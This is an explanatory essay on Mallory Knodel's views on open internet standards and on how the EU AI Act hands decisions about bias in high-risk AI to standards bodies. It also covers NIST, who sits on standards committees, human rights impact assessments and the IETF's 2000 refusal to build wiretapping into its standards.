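# Mallory Knodel on AI governance and technical standards

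## Knodel's work and how technical standards are made

Mallory Knodel is an American technologist who works on human rights inside the organisations that write the internet's technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed description of how to build, test or manage a product, system or process. Standards make the internet interoperable, meaning that systems from different makers can work together. For example, a phone from one company can load a page from another company's server. The organisations that write standards, called standards bodies, range from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can join the debate on a mailing list, to a United Nations agency in which only governments vote. Since late 2024 Knodel has also written and spoken about AI, mostly about AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps, and more briefly about whether AI companies will ever agree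 on open standards. Open standards are made in a public process that anyone may join, and adopting them is voluntary.

### Career and writing

Knodel is executive director of the Social Web Foundation, which supports social networks that connect to one another through open protocols (protocols are the rules by which computers exchange messages). Before that she was chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group, and earlier she worked for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. She had left CDT by January 2025, when her biography in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, listed the job as a former one. Her time on the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the long-term design of the internet, overlapped with her time at CDT. An old IETF profile lists both posts as current, and her website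 now lists both as former. She still co-chairs the Human Rights Protocol Considerations research group, which belongs to the IETF's research counterpart and studies how protocol design affects people's rights.

She also founded a weekly newsletter, Internet Exchange. It started in about October 2023, judging by a post from her account @mallory@techpolicy.social that marked its first year on 5 October 2024.

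Her main dated writing and interviews on AI fall within eleven months:

- **December 2024.** Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, examined whether AI features are compatible with encryption that lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message. The nine authors, from New York University and Cornell, revised the paper in March 2025.
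- **January 2025.** She discussed the same problem on the podcast Lock and Code, in Malwarebytes' *The new rules for AI and encrypted messaging, with Mallory Knodel* (2025).
- **10 January 2025.** Knodel (2025), in *What Trump’s Return Means For Encryption*, gave one section to AI. She predicted that companies in an AI-driven market would seldom choose privacy over data, and that the new administration would probably not make them.
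- **27 February 2025.** Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, turned the research paper into advice for regulators, companies and the public.
- **12 October 2025.** She and the trade-policy scholar Burcu Kilic talked to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press about an essay they had published in Internet Exchange that July. The transcript is Hendrix (2025), in *The Open Internet is Dead. What Comes Next?*

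Knodel also co-wrote *People, Protocols and AI*, an Internet Exchange essay on power and governance in open social networks, with Sigal, Theodule and two others. Two further articles, on messaging interoperability (January 2025) and the economics of a closed internet (May 2026), concern standards but not AI.

None of these pieces discusses the EU AI Act or NIST, the US standards agency. Knodel comments only briefly on AI standards themselves, most clearly in one answer in the October podcast. She told Hendrix that companies have "no incentive to interoperate when it comes to AI", and that if AI standards come at all, regulation will have to require them.

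### From proposal to adoption

The IETF's current work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across several online services, illustrates the early stages of making a standard. Someone first has to persuade other engineers that a problem needs a shared solution. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes how Jonathan Rosenberg and another participant held a side meeting during the IETF's Montreal gathering and wrote a trial charter for a possible working group. A charter matters because it defines what a group may and may not work on.

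Drafting often starts before any group exists. *AI Protocols* (IETF, October 2025), an Internet-Draft, surveyed the protocols that companies already use to connect agents to tools and to one another. Its stated aim was only to prepare for possible standards work. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so posting one gives it no official standing, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Most people who post drafts have some that expire, and Knodel's IETF profile lists six, including one on terminology and one that proposed a definition of end-to-end encryption.

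The next stage is slow. The IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, decide by consensus rather than by vote, a practice that Mark Nottingham, a veteran of both, has written about at length. The chair of an IETF working group judges whether the group has properly answered the remaining objections rather than counting supporters, so one engineer with a sound technical point can hold up a text that large companies want.

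Similar objections were already shaping the agent work in the summer of 2026. Some engineers had proposed using the domain name system, the internet's address book, to publish descriptions of what each AI agent can do. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) reports that many participants in the relevant group resisted. They pointed out that there is no agreed vocabulary for such descriptions, that the plan would misuse a type of record meant for other things, and that it could multiply the number of queries. The prevailing view was that the domain name system should hold only an agent's basic contact point and a separate initiative should work out how agents find one another.

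When a text completes this process, the IETF publishes it as a numbered document called an RFC, though not every RFC is a standard. The survey of censorship techniques that Knodel wrote with five others was at draft 09 in March 2023 and was published as RFC 9505 that November. It describes censors' methods of blocking traffic so that protocol designers can take them into account, but it doesn't specify anything to build.

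Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee its use. Messaging Layer Security, an IETF standard for encrypting group chats, was published as an RFC in 2023, but Knodel (2025) described its adoption as slow in *A Playbook for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging Interoperability*. Signal's protocol, which is not a standard, did spread after WhatsApp adopted it in 2016 and brought it to a billion users. Knodel warned that without complete specifications from an open body, WhatsApp would control the details of how rival apps connect to it under the EU's Digital Markets Act. This history counts against any simple faith in open standards, including hers, because a company with enough users can settle a technical question before the engineers have finished discussing it.

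Knodel (2026) argued in *From the Commons to Rentierism* that standards determine what is technically possible, while regulation can require companies to put it into practice, and that dominant firms otherwise have little reason to open their networks. Recognition by another standards body can also encourage adoption, without requiring it. In October 2025, Internet Exchange (2025) noted that W3C's guidelines for making websites usable by disabled people had become an international standard of ISO and IEC, which makes it easier for more countries to adopt them formally.

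### Who decides in each kind of body

W3C went to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) because governments treat some standards bodies very differently from others. World Trade Organization rules encourage states to base national requirements on international standards, which in practice has mostly meant standards from ISO and IEC, both non-governmental, and from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The IETF and W3C have shaped the internet far more but have less formal recognition.

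| | IETF and W3C | ISO and IEC | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Individuals at the IETF; member organisations at W3C, which also invites public comment | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | Government delegations, with companies and others in a lesser role |
| Who decides | Participants, by consensus | National bodies, which seek consensus and then vote | Member states, which alone can vote |
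| Main field | The internet and the web | Almost every industry, including electrical goods and software | Telephone, mobile and satellite networks |

For an outsider, the practical difference is in the first row. A campaigner who wants to change an IETF draft can write to the mailing list at any time. To change an ISO draft, they must first get a place on a national committee, and to change an ITU draft, they usually have to persuade a government.

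Two other organisations matter for AI but don't fit any of these columns. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks and participates in other standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC (CEN-CENELEC) are European associations of national standards bodies, and the European Commission has asked them to write the standards that add detail to the AI Act.

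### Rights groups after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency and its allies were collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. The IETF treated this as an engineering problem. In 2014 it published an RFC titled *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, and its engineers later designed protocols that encrypt much more internet traffic.

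Knodel told Hendrix that she, ARTICLE 19 (the transcript has "Article 18"), the American Civil Liberties Union and several others began to take part in standards bodies at about the same time, in 2014 and 2015. They were concerned about surveillance, free expression and the concentration of online services in a few firms. She said that dominant companies were already involved in standards work, and that the changes they propose tend to suit their own position. In an interview with Revolution.Social she added another motive. Small digital rights groups had learned that one large corporation could undo years of their work from the top down, and that "nothing was durable at all". A protocol is harder to undo than a company's privacy policy once millions of machines run it.

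Rights groups were already involved in technical standards before 2014, however. CDT (2023) dates its own W3C membership to 1997 and its first IETF meeting to 2001. The IETF itself had declined in 2000 to build wiretapping requirements into its standards. Snowden's disclosures made more groups willing to spend money on this work and engineers more willing to listen to them. CircleID's *Human Rights and Standards Development Organizations* (2024) describes a dozen-year dispute between participants who consider rights policy and technical design separate matters and others who want to keep out any protocol whose makers cannot show that it respects human rights.

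The effort largely succeeded on encryption but not on concentration, as Knodel openly acknowledges. She told Hendrix that the new protocols kept people's data away from network operators and rival companies, but the services people had chosen still gathered it in huge private stores, which now feed large language models. Her 2026 essay explains that encrypting the requests a browser sends to the internet's address book hides them from the local internet provider, but has also moved many of them to a handful of global companies. Knodel concludes that a privacy gain at one layer can strengthen a monopoly at another.

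### CDT's case for open bodies over the ITU

In March 2023, while Knodel was its chief technology officer, CDT stated its preference among standards bodies in a submission to the UN human rights office. The submission cites Knodel's censorship draft and one of her social media posts, but it lists no author, and its arguments are CDT's and not necessarily hers.

CDT defines open standards as those developed through a public process, with consensus decisions, participants from industry, government and civil society, and voluntary adoption. CDT argued that the ITU does not meet this definition because only member states can vote. The ITU also lacks human rights experts and public interest advocates, and requiring them to join a national delegation keeps more of them out. The IETF, by contrast, has deliberately built up such expertise.

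The ITU's record is the more persuasive part of the case. CDT noted that while the IETF and W3C were making privacy a routine part of new work, the ITU pursued standards for wiretapping and for deep packet inspection, in which network equipment reads the contents of passing traffic. The ITU was also the venue for "New IP", a proposed redesign of the internet's core that CDT thought would weaken the open standards bodies. New IP never became a standard, so it is evidence only of what some states wanted. The inspection standard is better evidence of the ITU's own conduct because the ITU adopted it.

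ITU standards are binding only where a state has written them into its own law. CDT inferred from the voting rule that the standards are not voluntary, but that rule determines who votes on a text, not who must follow it. CDT also stated its real worry, that some governments were pushing to write the standards into law.

The ITU has since changed its language. Its *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* describes a joint aim with ISO and IEC to embed human rights in standards and calls for input from civil society. In November 2025 the ITU followed with its *Comparative study* (2025), which surveys how ISO, IEC, the IETF and others handle human rights in standards. This partly addresses the complaint about expertise, but governments still hold the vote, which was the root of CDT's objection.

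CDT acknowledged that voluntary standards cannot make companies build what they don't want to build, and wrote that legislation works better for that purpose. It wanted laws to set the goals, and standards to provide workable ways of reaching them. It also thought that some technologies should have no standard if one would help spread something dangerous. CDT mentioned AI only once in the submission, to warn that governments might use technical standards to hand off their own duty to provide basic protections.

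## How AI laws hand decisions to standards bodies

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year after CDT gave that warning, and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. It borrowed this method from product safety law, in which legislation sets the essential requirements for a toy or machine and standards describe how to meet them. According to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), the AI Act is the first law to use this method to protect fundamental rights as well.

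The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as one example. Its provider must, among other things, check the training data for bias. Several bodies help settle what that duty means before the software goes on sale.

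### From the legal text to the CE mark

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. For example, if a CV sorter learned from ten years of hiring decisions, its provider would have to check whether the employers had favoured men. The article doesn't specify how to test for bias or how much is acceptable.

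The Commission passed that question to CEN and CENELEC by asking them for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the request to 22 May 2023. The request covered ten subjects. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) quotes the part on data, which calls for procedures to detect and address bias and "potential for proxy discrimination". Proxy discrimination happens when a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, stands in for ethnicity or another protected trait. The Commission also wanted the standards to minimise risks to fundamental rights, but it didn't ask for a separate standard on those rights. In January 2025 it drafted a revised request that told the two bodies to gather expertise in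 fundamental rights and data protection.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards, with experts who come through national standards bodies. By July 2025 it had approved two documents related to bias, neither of which is a standard. One is a general document on data governance, and the other is based on an ISO and IEC specification for treating unwanted bias in certain machine learning tasks. Davis and Schmidt found that both avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to correct it properly. Two further documents, one on dataset quality and one on measures and requirements for managing bias, were still drafts.

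A finished text has no special legal effect until the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can send back a draft that doesn't meet the request. The reference doesn't include the text, which standards bodies usually sell. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must give two non-profit groups four harmonised standards they had asked for, because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. Gornet and Maxwell note that the ruling seems to leave the standards bodies' copyright intact, and that it may require disclosure only on request.

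Once a standard is published in the Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning it counts as meeting the matching legal requirements. Providers can ignore the standard and show another way that their checks are good enough, but they then carry the burden of proof. Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court in the 2024 case, thought no manufacturer would take that commercial risk.

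Finally, someone has to assess whether the product complies, and for a CV sorter that is the provider itself. Providers of some other systems can avoid an outside inspection only if they apply harmonised standards, which gives them another reason to do so. The provider then signs a declaration and puts on the CE mark without any public authority having approved the product. Gornet and Maxwell recall that breast implants and glucose monitors with the CE mark turned out to be seriously defective, and they expect people to misread the mark on an AI system as a sign that it respects their rights.

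### Who decides what counts as fair

The bias check involves more than technique because it depends on what fairness means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer's records count 50 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. A CV sorter that matched those records perfectly would select 50 men and 30 women. That is fair if fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, but not if it means giving men and women the same chance of selection. Software can do both here only by ignoring the qualifications. The records themselves may also be biased, if earlier managers underrated women.

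A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. As Gornet and Maxwell recount, critics accused it of penalising African Americans by one measure of fairness, although it met another.

Choosing between such measures is a value judgement, and the EU's public institutions have so far delegated it. Parliament and the member states wrote that measures must be "appropriate", and the Commission asked for procedures. If the committee writes a single measure into the standard, its mainly technical experts will have chosen for every employer in Europe. If it lists several, each provider will choose, and Gornet and Maxwell expect providers to display whichever measure makes their system look unbiased. Davis and Schmidt describe a similar dilemma, in which the standards could be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the many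 settings in which companies use AI.

Gornet and Maxwell would let standards define a common vocabulary and the available measures, and describe how a company should organise its checks. Regulators and judges would decide which measure suits a given use and how much unfairness, if any, is lawful. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard can reasonably set how much heat a fire door must withstand, but that a similar threshold for bias would in effect permit some discrimination.

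They are right about who should decide, but their proposal removes much of the certainty a company wants from a harmonised standard about when it has done enough. A narrower presumption might work better. Following the standard could count as proof that the provider examined its data competently, while leaving open whether the product discriminates. Either way, the presumption covers only the AI Act, so an applicant rejected by the software could still bring a claim under discrimination law.

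### Missed deadlines and new dates

None of this applies to CV sorters yet. The standards are late, and the EU has postponed the rules that depend on them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal |
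| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for the Act's list of high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The missed deadlines and new dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The postponement is part of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Without it, the rules for recruitment software would have started on 2 August.

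Only one standard is finished, and the rest were still in development in October. The Commission announced the finished one, EN 18286, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a provider sets up internally. Providers can now organise their compliance work around it, but they still have no harmonised standard for the bias check.

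The delay did not satisfy those who think the law is too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. Others worry about what companies do in the meantime. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published before the delay became law, argued that providers were working out for themselves what compliance meant. When a system later harms someone, courts and regulators will turn to the provider's own documents because they will have nothing else to measure the system against.

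Just Security cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Parents from immigrant backgrounds were hit hardest. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or a procedure for staff to review flagged cases. A standard would have helped only if officials had measured their errors and acted on them, so the scandal is stronger evidence for outside checks than for standards.

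The postponement eases this problem for now, since providers of recruitment software don't have to prove compliance before December 2027. If the bias standard is late again, providers will use their own definitions. Where harmonised standards are missing or do too little for fundamental rights, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. That would return the choice of a fairness measure to a public institution, though not to the legislature.

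### NIST and the US approach

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's presumption of conformity. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes harmful bias among the risks an organisation should address. Following it doesn't show that a company has obeyed any federal law.

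NIST also tests products without setting a pass mark. Its face recognition benchmark measures how often a system wrongly matches two different people and how often it fails to recognise the same person twice, with separate results for demographic groups. A false match can lead to a false accusation when police use the software, and a missed match can shut someone out of a service. Developers choose which error to reduce. Gornet and Maxwell show that the way the results are summarised also matters. An average across groups can hide very poor results for one group, while a comparison of only the best and worst groups can change completely with a small change in the test.

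US agencies have set a threshold for bias in hiring, however. Federal guidelines from 1978, which Just Security discusses, told employers how to compare selection rates between groups. As a rule of thumb, a gap should cause concern if a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In the example above, women's rate is 30% and men's is 50%, a ratio of three-fifths, so the CV sorter would attract scrutiny. The agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and neither they nor Congress has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Still, the rule weakens the claim that no one can set a threshold for bias without permitting discrimination, because a public body can use a threshold to decide when an employer has to explain itself.

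NIST's unit for advanced AI has meanwhile moved closer to industry standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and represents US interests against foreign rules that the department considers burdensome. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on voluntary standards for AI agents, partly so that agents from different makers can work together.

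### Knodel's argument about incentives

The reasons Knodel gave Hendrix for doubting AI standards suggest that voluntary efforts of this kind will struggle. She said that a company that wanted to be on the early internet had to follow the same protocols as everyone else, whereas an AI company gets ahead by collecting huge amounts of data and keeping them from its competitors. She thought that if regulation did lead to standards, compliance frameworks could perhaps force companies to use them in particular fields, such as government or health.

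Knodel is too absolute in saying that AI companies have no incentive to interoperate. Companies already share protocols for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Anthropic released one of these, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year without a regulator requiring it. An assistant is more useful when it can reach a customer's calendar and files, so its maker gains from a common way of connecting to them. ISO and IEC have also issued dozens of AI standards since they began working on them in 2017, mostly on management and terminology.

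Knodel's case for regulation is most convincing for what companies keep to themselves, because that is where they have least reason to act on their own. A shared connector doesn't reveal a model's training data, and a company gives up very little by adopting a standard on terminology. But a demanding standard for bias checks could expose weaknesses in the data that give a company its advantage. However, European law did call for standards, and most of them still don't exist more than three years after the request.

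Knodel was also wary of expecting too much from standards bodies. She told Hendrix that people should be careful about describing political and social issues in technical terms, since "technocracy is not a great alternative" to weak democratic politics. She said Russia and China are very active in these bodies because turning human disputes into debates over technical requirements suits authoritarian governments. She was speaking about standards and diplomacy in general, but the fairness example shows that the same thing can easily happen in an AI law.

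### Law for goals, standards for methods

CDT warned against delegation, and in 2023 it proposed that laws set the goals and standards supply the methods. It added that many standards bodies lacked both the expertise and the mandate to write standards that affect human rights.

The AI Act formally follows this division, but the division fails for bias, because whoever picks the measure of fairness also sets the goal. CDT's formula would work better if legislators chose the measure for each important use, or at least named a public authority to choose it. Legislators have sometimes faced pressure to be more specific. Canada's proposed AI law died in 2025 after critics complained, among other things, that it left its central terms for a ministry to define later.

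The EU still oversees the private committees that write the standards. The Commission decides what to request, supervises the drafting and can refuse the result. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission has so much control over them. Medina later went further, describing the standards bodies as merely preparing texts that the Commission adopts. In response to a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman nevertheless asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

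This control is real, but the Commission, the EU's executive, exercises it late in the process. Neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Gornet and Maxwell add that the Commission lacks the staff and technical means to examine every text fully. CDT's fear is therefore only partly borne out. The EU can still reject a standard that handles bias badly, but its elected legislators gave up the chance to decide how bias should be handled.

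Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more favorable to delegation, arguing that private, voluntary standards would govern AI better than traditional regulation does. They compare the two as they work in practice, and call private standards a "second-best" solution because an ideal one is out of reach. In their view, standards draw on the people who know the technology, adapt quickly and cross borders easily. Competing standards also let the market find the best approach, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. Governments, by contrast, have often chosen badly. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system with built-in access for law enforcement, and dropped it after a researcher found serious flaws. That record is a reason to be cautious about letting the Commission write common specifications.

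The Wi-Fi comparison doesn't apply to bias, however. People who buy a router notice a slow connection and can switch, but a rejected job applicant didn't choose the CV sorter and may not know it exists, so competition between standards will mostly serve employers. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that private standards are not binding and that the companies being governed may gain control of the rules. They think better design and government support can manage both problems. But they expect some of the demand for AI standards to come from audits and from courts that need a yardstick after something goes wrong, and much of that demand depends on law. The AI Act's delays also count against their claim about speed, since the legislators finished their part in 2024 and the standards bodies did not finish theirs.

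Slowness is an even bigger problem for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which can change several times while a committee works on one text. Researchers at Oxford have argued that traditional standards bodies should not set standards for frontier AI. The EU has done something close to that so far. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It pointed their makers to a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year. The code is easier to revise than a European standard, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

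## Who writes the standards and how human rights are weighed

Companies can dominate a standards committee without special voting rights, because taking part is slow and expensive and firms that have done it for decades know the procedures well. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) that large companies can pay staff to follow hundreds of multi-year projects at once. A civil society group or a small business may struggle to follow one.

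Travel and fees add to the cost. Meetings can take several weeks a year. When the report came out, a large company paid the ITU 31,800 Swiss francs annually to join one of its sectors, and a university in a rich country paid 3,975. Most drafting also happens in English, including at the ITU, which provides interpreters for its larger meetings but not for most of the detailed work.

Outsiders also have to find out what a committee is doing. The IETF publishes its drafts and email debates, but CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of participants, and their code of conduct forbids people from revealing who else attended a meeting. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the anti-lobbying campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a non-profit expert who waited nine months for access to documents.

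Multinationals have a further advantage because they can join the standards body of each country where they have an office and argue for the same position in several national delegations. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the European AI committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, confirmed on the record that experts from different countries sometimes defended each other's comments while working for the same company.

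The biggest advantage may be having a draft ready. When a committee asks for contributions, a company that already has an internal policy on managing AI risks can submit it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, pointed out that a company can comply more easily if the standard resembles its own policy. A standard can come to resemble a company's policy without bad faith, since engineers naturally recommend methods they know.

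Texts from ISO and IEC had a similar influence on the European committee. A Microsoft employee edited their AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large US companies pushed for Europe to use it for the AI Act's quality management duty. But that standard covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, until the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The result was EN 18286, the only harmonised standard finished so far.

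Another dispute was over the ISO and IEC definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The same expert said nobody on the international committee had objected until the European committee considered the definition as part of a law. In both disputes, European experts started from the international text but could still challenge it.

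### Who sits on the European AI committee

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of members of the committee, known as JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others described as members in colleagues' posts or conference biographies. It found 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
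| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure, that industry makes up 55% of the committee, combines corporations and consultancies. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so some may not represent industry. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

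A count based on LinkedIn could easily be wrong. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts take part, so the list misses at least 57 of them, and consultants have more reason than most people to advertise this work. If the committee had exactly 200 members and none of the missing ones came from industry, the industry share would be 39%. The group saw no reason to expect the list to be biased in this way. Commission officials agreed with its main finding, that industry is in the majority. They defended this as a feature of highly technical standards and said that civil society is better represented than in other product safety work.

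National committees provide better evidence because they decide how each country votes, and some publish their members. In the UK, which still takes part in European standards work despite leaving the EU, two of the 89 members of the national AI committee came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Four European organisations representing workers, consumers, environmental interests and small businesses receive EU money to participate. The ITU notes that they have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts but no vote.

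Numbers are only a rough guide to influence, however. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position the country has agreed, but can help shape it beforehand. A small active group can also help outsiders. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving rights protections through the working groups, where a good argument can still change a draft.

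### Knodel and Kilic on the word "open"

Industry capture means that companies control the rules meant to govern them. Knodel and Burcu Kilic described a version of it in their July 2025 essay "Big Tech Redefined the Open Internet to Serve Its Own Interests", which they later discussed with Hendrix. They argued that big technology companies threaten the open internet more than trade barriers or state censorship do.

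Knodel described an open internet as one where anyone can offer a service without asking permission, and where people can change one provider without affecting everything else. She said that large companies now present themselves as the defenders of this system, so that regulating them looks like an attack on the internet. As an example, Kilic recalled predictions that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would break the internet, which didn't happen. She hears a similar argument about AI, that the technology is too special and too technical for outsiders to regulate.

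Knodel separates rules about how the internet works from rules about how companies behave. The distinction is useful because some warnings about breaking the internet are right. A law requiring a wiretap in every connection would change the internet's protocols for everyone, but a law against a search engine favouring its owner's shopping site would not change them.

Knodel said that dominant firms propose changes to internet standards that suit them, and that they keep a lot of power after a standard is finished because they decide how to implement it and which partners to work with. She was talking about internet protocols, and the incentives are somewhat different in the European AI committee. A company can shape a protocol to make the network suit its services, but by shaping an AI Act standard it can also make its own legal duties lighter.

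The essay assumes that the internet was once much more open. Others doubt this. In *The Internet Infrastructure Has Never Been Open*, ten Oever (2026) argues that openness has always served those able to configure and use the underlying infrastructure. If so, opening a committee to more participants will mostly help groups that already have engineers. The remedies Knodel and Kilic propose, including stronger antitrust enforcement and public investment in infrastructure, would make sense under either history.

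### How a human rights impact assessment works

Broader membership would help, and a committee can also check its standard's possible effects on people. A human rights impact assessment is a structured way to find out whose rights a technology or standard may affect, how badly, and what would prevent the harm.

The research group that Knodel co-chairs has published guidance on doing this for internet protocols, as RFC 9620. Its authors are Grover and ten Oever (2024), in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, and Knodel is one of many people they thank for reviews and suggestions. The guidance is not an IETF standard, and engineers are free to ignore it. Together with OHCHR's recommendations to standards bodies, it suggests roughly six steps:

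1. **Screen the proposal.** The standards body checks each new project for serious risks to rights. Early checks work best, because a nearly finished draft is hard to change.
2. **Question the design.** Reviewers go through a questionnaire on about twenty topics. For example, it asks whether a protocol creates "choke points" that a censor could use and whether it can work without a single point of control.
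3. **Talk to people.** Engineers explain how they expect the technology to work, and the people it may affect explain what it could do to them.
4. **Examine working versions.** Where software already exists, reviewers test it or observe it in use, because the result can differ from what its designers expected.
5. **Act on the findings.** The committee changes the draft, limits its scope or abandons it, and publishes its reasons.
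6. **Follow up.** The body monitors the standard after adoption, amends it if necessary, and gives people a way to challenge it.

None of this produces a score, and Grover and ten Oever avoid recommending particular practices because IETF protocols are too varied. They also leave open how to balance rights against other design goals. They warn that a full assessment must cover how people build and use the technology as well as its design.

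Standards bodies differ in who can carry out a review. At the IETF, anyone, including the people a draft would affect, can read it and publish an assessment. In a closed committee, the companies that wrote the text may also assess it, and nobody outside can check their work. Publishing a closed committee's drafts would therefore do more for human rights at first than giving the committee another form to fill in.

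### An illustration: a standard for facial recognition data

In a hypothetical case, a camera maker asks a standards body to create a common format for face templates, the sets of numbers that facial recognition software computes from photographs. Police forces, airports and shops could then exchange templates even if they used software from different companies.

The proposal would need a full assessment because it could affect anyone who walks past a camera, and most of them would never have agreed to take part. The rights at stake include privacy, freedom of assembly and protection from discrimination.

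Grover and ten Oever ask whether an identifier is persistent, whether it works across several contexts, and whether a person can reset it. These questions reveal a problem with the format, because its whole purpose is to match faces across several contexts, and people can't replace their face as they would a stolen password.

Interviews would reveal a conflict that a technical test could miss. A man arrested after a false match would want more accurate software. Protest organisers might fear the software more if it were accurate, because police could use it to identify everyone in a crowd. A committee that looked only at error rates would treat every gain in accuracy as good for both.

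The committee would then have three main options. It could publish the format with advice on responsible use, which buyers could ignore. It could write a narrower standard for checking travellers against their own passports, which would keep the template on the passport and make it useless in any other system. Or it could decide not to write a standard.

The narrower standard would give airports most of what they need, and its protection wouldn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. The committee should refuse the general format, because easy matching across databases is both its main benefit and its main danger. If the committee refuses, the largest vendor's private format might spread instead, without any public review. But a common standard would make the technology cheaper and easier to connect everywhere, which is why CDT argued in 2023 that some technologies should have no standard.

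### The wiretapping precedent

Standards bodies have turned down this kind of work before. In 1999, engineers designing internet telephone equipment asked whether they should build in features for wiretapping, as telephone companies often had to by law. The IETF opened a mailing list on the question, which attracted nearly 500 subscribers, and then debated it at a meeting in Washington. Few people there strongly supported the idea, many opposed it, and a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

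The IETF (2000) then announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It gave mostly practical reasons. Laws differ between countries, so a global body is the wrong place to meet one government's demands. A hidden way to intercept calls also makes a system more complex and less secure, even when nobody is using it. The IETF encouraged anyone who built such features to publish how they worked, so that others could find the flaws.

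One argument at the meeting was that someone would build the features anyway, so the people who understood the technology should do it. That prediction was reasonable, because some telephone standards bodies had already added them. The IETF's refusal to add them kept a deliberate weakness out of protocols that everyone uses. It didn't end wiretapping, because, as the IETF acknowledged, existing tools could easily tap unencrypted internet traffic.

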